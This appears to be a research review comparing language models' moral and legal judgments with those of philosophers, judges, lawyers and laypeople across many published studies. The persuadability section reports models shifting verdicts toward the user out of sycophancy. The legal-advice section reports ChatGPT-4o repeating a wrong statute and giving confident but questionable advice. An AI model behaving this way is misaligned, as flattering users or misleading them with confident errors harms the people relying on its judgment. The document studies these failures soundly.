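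The last argument is that some of the philosophers' criteria were too strict. MoReBench's instructions asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of them to make them more general, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

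Holding a benchmark to its own instructions is reasonable, and the rise in scores shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording. But a more general criterion is also easier to meet. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Like the question of whether slavery is wrong, a criterion that nearly every model meets can't show which model is best.

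No people took either version of the test. Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, models that meet 60% of the philosophers' criteria could be doing better than people, worse, or about the same. If another group of philosophers wrote analyses and met only 65%, the models would look like experts. But if untrained people also met 65%, the benchmark would not be measuring expertise. MoReBench therefore doesn't show whether models are closer to philosophers or to laypeople.

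The checklists also focus mainly on considerations, so two models could earn the same score and recommend opposite actions, as with the Defining Issues Test.

### Inaction, "no" and other biases

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested recommendations for bias. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The moral dilemmas were fairly realistic, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or expose unethical practices.

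People often prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did, even when acting might have helped more people. In the problems about cooperation, the models were also more altruistic than the participants, for example by endorsing donations or help for a competitor.

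The models' tendency to answer "no" shows up when researchers ask the same question in opposite ways. In an invented example, a model says yes 30% of the time when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and 20% of the time when another nurse in the same situation asks whether she should stay silent. Since answering "no" to the second nurse means advising her to report, the model advises the first nurse to report 30% of the time and the second 80% of the time.

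Cheung and colleagues found this bias again in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third, with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In the everyday conflicts, the models showed both biases and people showed neither. GPT-4o may have been an exception. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports in its abstract that GPT-4o did not share the tendency to answer "no".

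Some philosophers would defend a preference for inaction, since many think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, which suggests they weren't applying that principle. The models' tendency to answer "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question asks about acting or refraining.

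Of the two biases, the tendency to answer "no" is better evidence that models have a pattern of their own. People also prefer inaction, and a model that always gives the most common answer will exaggerate whatever most people prefer, so models' stronger preference for inaction could be a side effect of how little their answers vary. This can't explain the tendency to answer "no", because people don't share it.

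A fourth experiment suggests that the pattern comes from training models to be chatbots. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that developers had trained to be a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems to have made the model less like ordinary people on these two biases, whereas Almeida and colleagues expected that training on people's ratings would, if anything, make models more like them.

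Models also respond to details of layout that few people would notice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a model's choice between two options can depend on their order, or on whether they are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up. This is a problem for studies that copy a human questionnaire exactly, because a model may be responding to the labels rather than the dilemma. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions and answer options as earlier human participants, to make the comparison direct, and tested the models' sensitivity to layout separately.

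Zhu and Lazar, who are generally sceptical of claims that models reason badly about ethics, cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They accept that a model can write an excellent checklist and still be swayed by irrelevant framing. Most philosophers also know the relevant distinctions and still respond to the wording of the disease problem.

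But researchers have mostly tested models and philosophers for different biases. In models, Cheung and colleagues varied whether "yes" meant acting, and Oh and Demberg varied the order and labels of the options within a question. In philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of whole cases and whether outcomes were described as lives saved or deaths. A model's answers could depend heavily on labels but not on whether the trolley switch case came before or after the push case, or the reverse. *A moral Turing test* is closer to the trolley experiments. It found that GPT-3.5's verdicts, like people's, depended on how a scenario was framed, possibly more strongly. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the study compared it with ordinary people.

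None of these experiments gave models and philosophers the same order or framing tests, so they can't show which group a model's biases resemble. The disease problem would be a poor choice for such a comparison, because philosophers and other academics responded to it in almost the same way. The shark case would be better if the ethicists' apparent advantage over laypeople held up in a new sample. Researchers would also need to write new versions of the case. They would have to test current models, because most of the bias experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and chatbot training has changed since then.

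## Whom models resemble on legal questions

Researchers have given judges, law students and a model the same legal case, whereas none of the moral experiments gave models and philosophers the same test of bias. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal in which federal judges had favoured the more sympathetic defendant. Like the original researchers, they varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The law students had shown the same pattern, while sympathy, not precedent, had strongly affected the judges' decisions.

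Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by another model, Claude, and lightly edited by Posner and Saran. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

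In their second experiment, published as "Silicon Formalism", Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the road-accident case about which state's law applies, with the same variations given to 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 was right every time. "Silicon Formalism" reports that the judges were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two states.

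### Is following the law the same as expertise?

If legal training teaches people to apply rules accurately, as the traditional account holds, GPT-5 applied them better than the experts did. But if experienced judges can sense when a precedent shouldn't decide a case, a model that always follows the law may lack that ability, as students do. If the benchmark is simply what judges decide, GPT-4o did badly.

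Posner favours the second reading. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suggested that models learn the "official story" of law because they train on judicial opinions, which give legal reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. That would explain why GPT-4o didn't act on sympathy even when told to consider it, since judges hardly ever write that they decided a case because they liked someone.

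Posner's worry seems right about precedent, since GPT-4o may have relied too heavily on one that was deliberately weak. But GPT-4o ignored the defendant's personality, and in that respect it judged the case better than the judges did, although it resembled them less.

GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply a choice-of-law rule. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can apply the standard, because deciding which state has the most significant connection to a dispute takes judgment, and a case built to have a clear answer requires little. Neither experiment varied whether following the law would defeat its purpose. Researchers could test whether a model departs from precedent when it should by making the precedent binding in half the versions of a case and easy to distinguish in the other half. An expert should follow the precedent much more often when it is binding. A model that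 followed it equally often in both halves would be the kind of formalist Posner fears.

### A hidden fee

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Yonathan Arbel compared eight models with laypeople and with legal professionals. In the study's scenario, a company tells a customer, in conversation and in a flyer, that it charges no fees. He later discovers that it charges $2.99 for each payment it processes, as the fine print of his contract allows. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much he consented to the fee, how fair it is, and how likely a court is to enforce it.

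The human answers came from an earlier study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers. Laypeople saw more consent than the professionals did and were more confident that a court would enforce the fee. Arbel averaged each model's answers to the three questions and calculated how far they were from each group's averages:

distance = √[(difference in consent)² + (difference in fairness)² + (difference in enforcement)²]

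Suppose laypeople average 4 for consent, 3 for fairness and 5 for enforcement, while lawyers average 3, 2 and 4. A model that averages 4, 2 and 5 is at a distance of 1 from the laypeople and √2, or about 1.4, from the lawyers. It counts as closer to laypeople, even though its answer about fairness is exactly the lawyers' answer. (These averages are invented.)

Five of the eight models were closer to laypeople, and the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium, were closer to the professionals. Eight tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 36% of the time, so this split is hardly evidence that models in general lean towards laypeople. The results also varied by question. On average, the models were about midway between the two groups on consent, close to laypeople on enforcement, and closer to the professionals on fairness.

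Arbel had also instructed the models to answer as laypeople. Each session used a persona from a nationally representative pool, with instructions to simulate that person's knowledge, values and beliefs. One persona was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education, an IQ of 102 and a "warm, compassionate, and responsible style". Three of the eight models still came closer to people with legal training.

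When Arbel removed the personas, six of the eight models moved further from the laypeople, but the models' distance from the professionals didn't change significantly. Arbel concludes that models don't talk like law school graduates by default, but the five-to-three split comes from models that were playing ordinary Americans.

It is also unclear who the professionals were. The article's main text describes them as people from Harvard and Yale law schools, but a footnote mentions clerks in California courts and a later sample that included 43 lawyers. A Yale law student and a California court clerk may have quite different ideas about what a court will enforce.

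All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Arbel emphasises that laypeople ranked the three in the same order, but the professionals did too, so the ranking can't show which group a model resembles.

### Carelessness and consent

Arbel ran two other experiments, for which the only human answers came from laypeople. One concerned negligence. Legal textbooks, especially those influenced by economics, stress whether a precaution was worth its cost. But in Christopher Jaeger's study, laypeople using a 21-point scale rated someone about 5 points more negligent for skipping a precaution that 90% of people take than for skipping one that 10% take. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed their ratings by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

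Arbel gave the same cases to seven models, with and without personas.

| | Effect of how common the precaution is | Effect of whether it is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Models with lay personas | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models without personas | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Like laypeople, the models gave common practice more weight than cost, and Arbel takes this as a sign that they have learned how people judge carelessness. But they gave cost far more weight than laypeople did, especially when they were not asked to play a layperson. Without personas, the models gave common practice only about 1.3 times as much weight as cost, compared with 4.5 times for people. Arbel suggests that models may have picked up the textbooks' emphasis on cost. If so, a model answering without a persona falls somewhere between the public and the textbooks. Practising lawyers may also fall between the two,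 but nobody tested them on these cases.

The other experiment concerned a shop assistant who lies to get a customer to buy a product. The customer wants only the reward points and plans to give the product away. In one version, the assistant says the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the assistant describes the product correctly but lies about the points. In Sommers's original study, people said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more in that version (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7).

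Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, but their average ratings were only 2.4 and 2.1. So the models ranked the two lies as laypeople did, while their low ratings in both versions were closer to the standard legal view of deception. Arbel speculates that developers' efforts to make models behave ethically lowered the ratings. If so, a model's ratings could resemble a lawyer's here only because its developer trained it to be strict about consent.

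### Sentences near the middle

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence with those given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude under several styles of prompt. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but it treats the average as a minimum standard and suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

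A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are without being more accurate. Suppose four judges sentence the same offender to 2, 4, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 3 years on average. Any sentence between 3 and 9 years is closer than that. A model that gives 4 years differs from the average by only 2 years, but whether it is more accurate than the judges depends on what the correct sentence is.

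| Correct sentence | Judges' average error | Error of a model that says 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 4 years | 6 years |

If the offender deserves 10 years, the model is further from the right answer than the judges are on average, and one of the judges is exactly right.

The study's measure is based on a sound idea. Judges who are too harsh and judges who are too lenient partly cancel each other out, so the average sentence is never further from the correct one than the judges are on average. The same is guaranteed for a model that matches the average exactly, but not for one that is only close to it, as the last row of the table shows.

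The models' smaller variation has the same weakness. It is unfair for two people who committed the same crime to receive very different sentences, and a model could reduce that unfairness. But a model that gave every offender five years would have no variation and still be useless. Two cases are too few to rule out that the models overlook relevant differences between cases. Researchers would need to change facts that should affect a sentence, such as the victim's injuries, and check whether the models' sentences change about as much as the judges' do.

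### The text and purpose of a rule

Nunes and colleagues tested how 13 models judge whether someone has broken a rule, and compared eight of them with laypeople. One rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots violates both its text and its purpose. A guest in brand-new shoes violates only the text, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet violates only the purpose.

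To rule out memorised answers, Nunes and colleagues wrote new vignettes to match published ones. For example, an unruly pet monkey in a restaurant that bans dogs became a squawking parrot. They gave each of 115 people either the old or the new vignettes, and gave both sets to four models whose training had ended before the new ones were written. They expected the two sets to produce the same results.

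Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people gave the text less weight in the new vignettes. Violating the text raised their agreement that someone had broken the rule by 3.1 points on a 7-point scale in the old vignettes and by 2.8 points in the new ones. All four models showed the same shift. They could not have learned it from published results, since even the researchers had not expected it. This is strong evidence that the models weren't just repeating what they had read about the old vignettes. Four newer and smaller models also showed the shift, and across all the prompts and rating scales their answers had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's (the lowest was 0.78).

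Applying a "no shoes" rule as most people would does not demonstrate legal expertise, and no lawyers took part. Earlier research found that lawyers give a rule's text more weight than laypeople do. On the old vignettes, violating the text raised the four original models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, at least as much as it raised people's. This may resemble how lawyers judge, but the uniformity of the models' answers could also explain it. On the new vignettes, the increase was 2.6 to 3.5 points for the models, a range that includes the laypeople's 2.8.

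Nunes and colleagues also tested whether models answer differently when told to answer quickly or to wait. People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who have to wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. Telling a model "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" does not reduce the time it has. Such instructions did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Two of the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, changed their answers as people do. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to wait, the reverse of what people do.

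Nunes and colleagues argue that ignoring the instruction is the competent response. Hurried people may answer differently because they haven't had time to think, but that reason doesn't apply to a model. If they are right, a model that resembles people less may be judging better, and a comparison with laypeople alone can't distinguish a model that has improved on lay judgment from one that merely differs from it.

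Letting models actually reason for longer made little difference. The researchers tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Three showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight at higher levels, whereas people given more time rely on the text more. The researchers compare the models' steadiness to fluent mastery of a concept, which is plausible, but such fluency doesn't distinguish lawyers from anyone else, since most adults can also tell at once whether a guest has broken a rule about shoes.

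### Reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues asked about legal standards, which, unlike rules, often leave people with no text to look up. They asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering and how many weeks late a builder may run. About half the people gave the ideal amount and the rest gave the reasonable amount, so the human benchmark for reasonableness comes from roughly 250 people. Each model answered every question 20 times.

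Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well. The models' typical answers were mostly close to people's, but the distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, often because the models' answers were so uniform. For example, nearly all of these answers gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give, which the researchers describe as treating a standard like a rule.

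Some typical answers were also far apart.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time for which a former employee may not work for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

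Patel and colleagues see signs here that models favour governments and companies, though they call the finding preliminary. Legal knowledge could also explain the answers to at least two questions. American federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and requires it to detain many people during that time. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. An immigration lawyer might also say 90 days because the number is familiar from the statute, without necessarily favouring the government. The study has no lawyers' answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

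The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of people with a bachelor's degree than to those of people with less education (Cohen's d = 0.25). That isn't evidence of legal expertise, since few of the graduates had studied law. The answers were a little closer to those of men than of women, of white people than of others, and of people over 44 than of younger people. None of these traits makes a person better at judging questions like how late a builder may finish.

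### Models as jurors

Patel and colleagues mention the possibility of "silicon jurors". A mock trial can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Arbel suggests that people who can't afford a mock jury could try out their arguments on models. A model that judged carelessness as a law professor does would be a poor guide to how a jury would judge it.

Uniform answers are a serious problem when models stand in for jurors. Suppose 70% of the public would find a driver negligent. The chance that twelve randomly drawn jurors would all start out thinking so is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, so nearly every jury will begin with some disagreement. Twelve copies of a model that always gives the majority's answer will agree at once. A lawyer who relied on them would learn which side most people favour, but not how likely the jury is to split or what might change a doubter's mind.

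Giving models different personas might restore some of the disagreement, but it would have to resemble the disagreement among real jurors. Arbel cites research in which groups of models interacted in some of the ways human groups do, but neither Arbel nor Patel and colleagues had models deliberate together as jurors do.

### How far advocates can sway a model

In court, two sides try to persuade whoever decides the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge must be open enough to persuasion to give both sides a fair hearing, but not so easily persuaded that the better advocate can win a bad case.

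The study tested models on 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every appeal. Other models then acted as judges, in 20 set-ups that differed in the model used or in how much it reasoned before answering. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, and the two arguments always came from different advocates.

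Chance determined which side an advocate argued for. If a judge decided only on the merits of the case, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this:

persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If advocate A wins 75 of 100 trials and advocate B wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

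For each judge's most unequal pair of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, meaning that the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5 had applied the law without a mistake in the road-accident case, but when its successor GPT-5.1 judged these harder appeals, the stronger advocate won about 70% of the time. A model can therefore be a formalist when the law is clear but be swayed by the stronger advocate in harder cases.

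A low score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when set to reason as little as possible, but it seems to have been hard to persuade only because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, more often than if it had tossed a coin. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict least often, in 11% of trials. Almost all the models were more consistent when they decided the same case repeatedly without arguments, so randomness alone doesn't explain the changes.

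These are order effects, and they have no legal justification. But Suttle and Lillis didn't put human judges through the same trials, and the philosophers' results suggest that judges might not be immune. Appeal judges had disagreed on these cases, so a model that changed its verdict wasn't necessarily wrong either time, but its verdicts can't have rested on very firm reasons.

Suttle and Lillis think some models changed their verdicts because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which has little to do with law. In another test, each model first decided a case without any arguments and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large allowance for reasoning, changed its verdict 11% of the time when the prompt left out its earlier decision and 55% of the time when the prompt included it, as an ongoing conversation would. Sycophancy is less of a danger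 when two advocates disagree, because the model can't agree with both.

The content of the arguments did matter a little. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one of them a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. The one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The real arguments had persuaded at least one appeal judge, so the models' slight preference for them counts in the models' favor.

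### Nearest groups, task by task

Only the studies of the war-crimes appeal and the hidden fee allow a comparison between experts and a less expert group. GPT-4o was closer to the less expert group in the appeal, and the models split five to three in the fee case while role-playing laypeople. For the other studies, the last column of the table shows only how close models came to the one group researchers tested.

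| Task | Human groups | Models | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal | Federal judges and law students | GPT-4o | Law students |
| Choice of law after a road accident | Federal judges | GPT-5 | Unclear: it followed the law far more often than the judges |
| Hidden fee | Laypeople and legal professionals | Eight, with lay personas | Laypeople for five models, professionals for three |
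| Sentencing | Retired judges | GPT, Gemini and Claude | Unclear: near the judges' average, but no other group took part |
| Negligence | Laypeople | Seven | Unclear: the same priorities as laypeople, but more weight on cost |
| Consent after a lie | Laypeople | Eight | Unclear: the same pattern as laypeople, but much lower ratings |
| Text and purpose of a rule | Laypeople | Eight | Unclear: close to laypeople, but no lawyers took part |
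| Reasonable amounts | Laypeople | 26 | Unclear: often close to laypeople, but far more uniform |

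## Whether answering like an expert is expertise, and what follows for using models

A model that agreed with ethicists or judges on every case anyone had tried might have learned to judge as they do, or only to predict what they would say. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use arithmetic to explain why prediction isn't enough. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math problems would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. If most people said that 8 × 0.5 was more than 8, the system would give that answer too.

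Predicting how better-informed people would answer helps only as far as those people are right. A system that predicted mathematicians' answers would get almost every sum right. But many philosophers answer the disease problem differently depending on its wording, so the answers of a system that predicted theirs would also vary with the wording.

A 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and colleagues proposes ways to test models' moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one obstacle, the "facsimile problem", as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines competence as the capacity to produce acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. Whether a model answers for such reasons matters most in cases unlike any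 in the tests. According to UAB, the university of one of Haas's co-authors, the article argues that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Such evidence would matter a great deal if a hospital wanted a model to allocate organs for transplant.

### Judging experts by what they do

Larrick and Feiler define expertise by superior, reproducible performance. We call a chess master an expert because of how well she plays, without inspecting her thoughts, and it would be odd to ask more of a model without saying why. Human experts' explanations aren't always a good guide to their reasoning either, as the judges' written reasons in the war-crimes appeal suggest.

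This reply is good as long as "reproducible" covers new cases. A pupil who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 can't answer 13 × 14. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested passed such a test with new vignettes about rules, but passing required only ordinary competence. To show expert competence this way, a model would have to match experts on new cases where experts and laypeople disagree.

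Generalising to new cases also doesn't show that a model's judgment is good. A model that had thoroughly learned philosophers' susceptibility to framing would show it in a new disease problem too. New cases can therefore show that a model has learned to judge as experts do, but the value of that depends on how well the experts judge.

### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

Some researchers test models' reasoning more directly, by checking whether a model's reasons fit its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through upholding rules (Stage 4) to acting on universal principles (Stage 6). They gave thirteen models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to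 reason step by step, then with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another model assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses.

It placed 86% of them at Stages 5 and 6, compared with typically about 20% of people. Only 10% were at Stage 4, compared with about half of people. In most models, the reasons broadly fitted the choices. But a few, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model to talk like a mature moral reasoner without teaching it to reason like one.

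However, it is hard to say what a Stage 4 choice would be. In Kohlberg's theory, the stage depends on the reasons, and people at any stage can decide that Heinz should or should not steal. Someone who tells him not to steal may be upholding the law, or may think that the druggist has rights too. Only their reasons can distinguish the two, and the reasons in these responses were at Stage 5 or 6.

Kasat and colleagues also object that the models reasoned at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 to 5.61, whereas people's stages vary more. But a committed utilitarian would also appeal to a general principle on every dilemma, and could still give different advice about stolen food and a runaway trolley.

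The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may be circular, because developers train models to talk about rights and avoiding harm, and such talk earns a high stage. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary and, they say, scored lower. But it averaged 5.33, higher than six of the other models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether philosophers' reasons fit their choices any better than the models' do.

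A more direct test, which researchers could also give to philosophers, would change the fact that a model gives as its reason. If a model recommends that the bystander pull the switch and gives as its reason that five lives outweigh one, a researcher could put one person on the main track instead of five. If the model still recommended pulling the switch and gave the same reason, its recommendation would not depend on that reason.

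### Finding what matters in a messy story

Most published vignettes include some of the moral considerations that respondents would otherwise have to notice for themselves. In one that Kilov and colleagues used, Emma reviews a company's new product and finds it "potentially harmful to users". The question then mentions the damage that public criticism could do to the company's reputation, so it takes little moral skill to see what is at stake.

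In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published vignettes to 22 laypeople and six models, the newest from early 2025. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, drew a conclusion and said what further information would help. Another 590 laypeople compared pairs of answers. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. It also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and 586 laypeople rated the answers.

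The table shows how often a rater would be expected to prefer each source's list of relevant features to a layperson's, calculated from the study's estimates. "Similar" means there was no significant difference.

| | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Similar |
| o1 | 56% | Similar |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Similar | 45% |
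| Llama 3.3 | Similar | Similar |
| Philosophers | Not tested | Similar |

With the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than laypeople on any of the five tasks. With the new vignettes, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. None was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

Kilov and colleagues infer that earlier tests overstated models' ability because the vignettes highlighted what mattered. This may be right, but the models could also have seen the published vignettes in training, and the second experiment removed both advantages at once. To separate the two effects, researchers could write new vignettes in two versions, one without distractions and one full of them. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the best of several lay answers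 to each vignette but used each model's first answer.

The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five tasks. But the raters were also laypeople, who may not recognise subtle considerations, which is McGrath's problem again. Differences in style may have affected the ratings too. The models are now old, and Zhu and Lazar's checklists suggest that newer ones can produce most of the considerations philosophers raise, at least when asked for a list.

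*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that needs no raters. It checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after a story is changed in ways that shouldn't matter morally. Researchers could use a second model as the rater only if they already knew it was good at spotting moral features. A model that answered "someone might be harmed" to every story would still pass the stability test.

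### Reasonableness in place of correct verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference on AI, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose that tests of models' moral competence stop looking for correct verdicts in most cases. They surveyed 69 papers that tested this competence. Of these, 75% compared models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of online workers or experts, 41% tested consistency, and 15% assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. None checked whether a model's stated justification was what led to its verdict.

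Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most complicated moral questions, so there is no single answer to score a model against. They would hold a model to the standards that people in a diverse society hold one another to. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them and treat morally similar cases alike, and any mistakes should be reasonable. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even if they disagree with some of its verdicts.

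This suits questions such as whether Heinz should steal the drug, where marking one answer wrong would be arbitrary. But someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which cases are similar. Snoswell and colleagues also suggest comparing models with expert humans at each step of a justification, which still requires knowing who the experts are.

The proposal does have the advantage that researchers can apply it to people too. Many philosophers would score poorly on consistency, since their verdicts on the trolley cases change with the order in which they read them.

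### Which people to measure models against

If moral and legal expertise is real, professionals' answers are the better benchmark, and developers and researchers need to collect them rather than rely on high scores against a lay sample. *Position* (2026) calls for datasets in which experts record how moral norms apply to particular cases, which could help with both training and testing. But a model that judged better than the experts would lose points whenever it avoided their mistakes, as GPT-4o would have for ignoring the defendant's personality in the war-crimes appeal.

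If expertise isn't real, a model's agreement with philosophers is no reason to defer to the model. That wouldn't make lay answers correct, so researchers would have to rely on checks that favour neither group, such as whether the model has its facts right and whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

If expertise is partial, the benchmark should depend on the task. Lawyers are a sensible benchmark for how the law defines intention, because they have learned the definition. But they seem no better than laypeople at ignoring a bad outcome, so the target for that task should be to give the same answer whether the outcome is good or bad. A developer who trained a model on lawyers' answers to both kinds of question would teach it their hindsight bias along with their knowledge.

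### Standing in for survey participants

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey participants wants the answers those participants would have given, including their mistakes. For this purpose, even real expertise is a defect. Most of the models that Kasat and colleagues tested would talk about principles if asked why Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, while many people would just say that stealing is against the law. A survey that used these models would therefore overstate how often the public reasons from principles.

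A model can stand in for judges in a study only if it answers as judges do, and researchers can't tell whether it does without testing some judges. A model therefore can't replace professionals in research on whether professionals differ from laypeople. Once someone has checked it against the relevant group, it might help with later work, such as trying out many wordings of a vignette before paying people to read the best ones.

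### Advising people

People seem willing to act on a model's legal advice. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law and got answers from ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers. Laypeople in Britain rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

| | Participants | ChatGPT-4o | Lawyers |
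|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new participants | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The preference for ChatGPT-4o was significant in both experiments that hid the source (Cohen's d = 0.55 and 0.37), but not when participants knew who had written the advice. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two sources apart only slightly better than chance. Given one answer from each source, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time.

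Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was accurate, and two of their examples suggest why that matters. In one, a man has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT-4o repeated this name and said the section covered obstructing the road. The lawyer took the ticket to be under a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what that Act prohibits. In the other, a council has refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT-4o advised complying, while the lawyer pointed out that a fence of the permitted height usually needs no permission, whatever its material. Two examples can't show which source was more accurate overall, but a client who followed ChatGPT-4o's more confident-sounding advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

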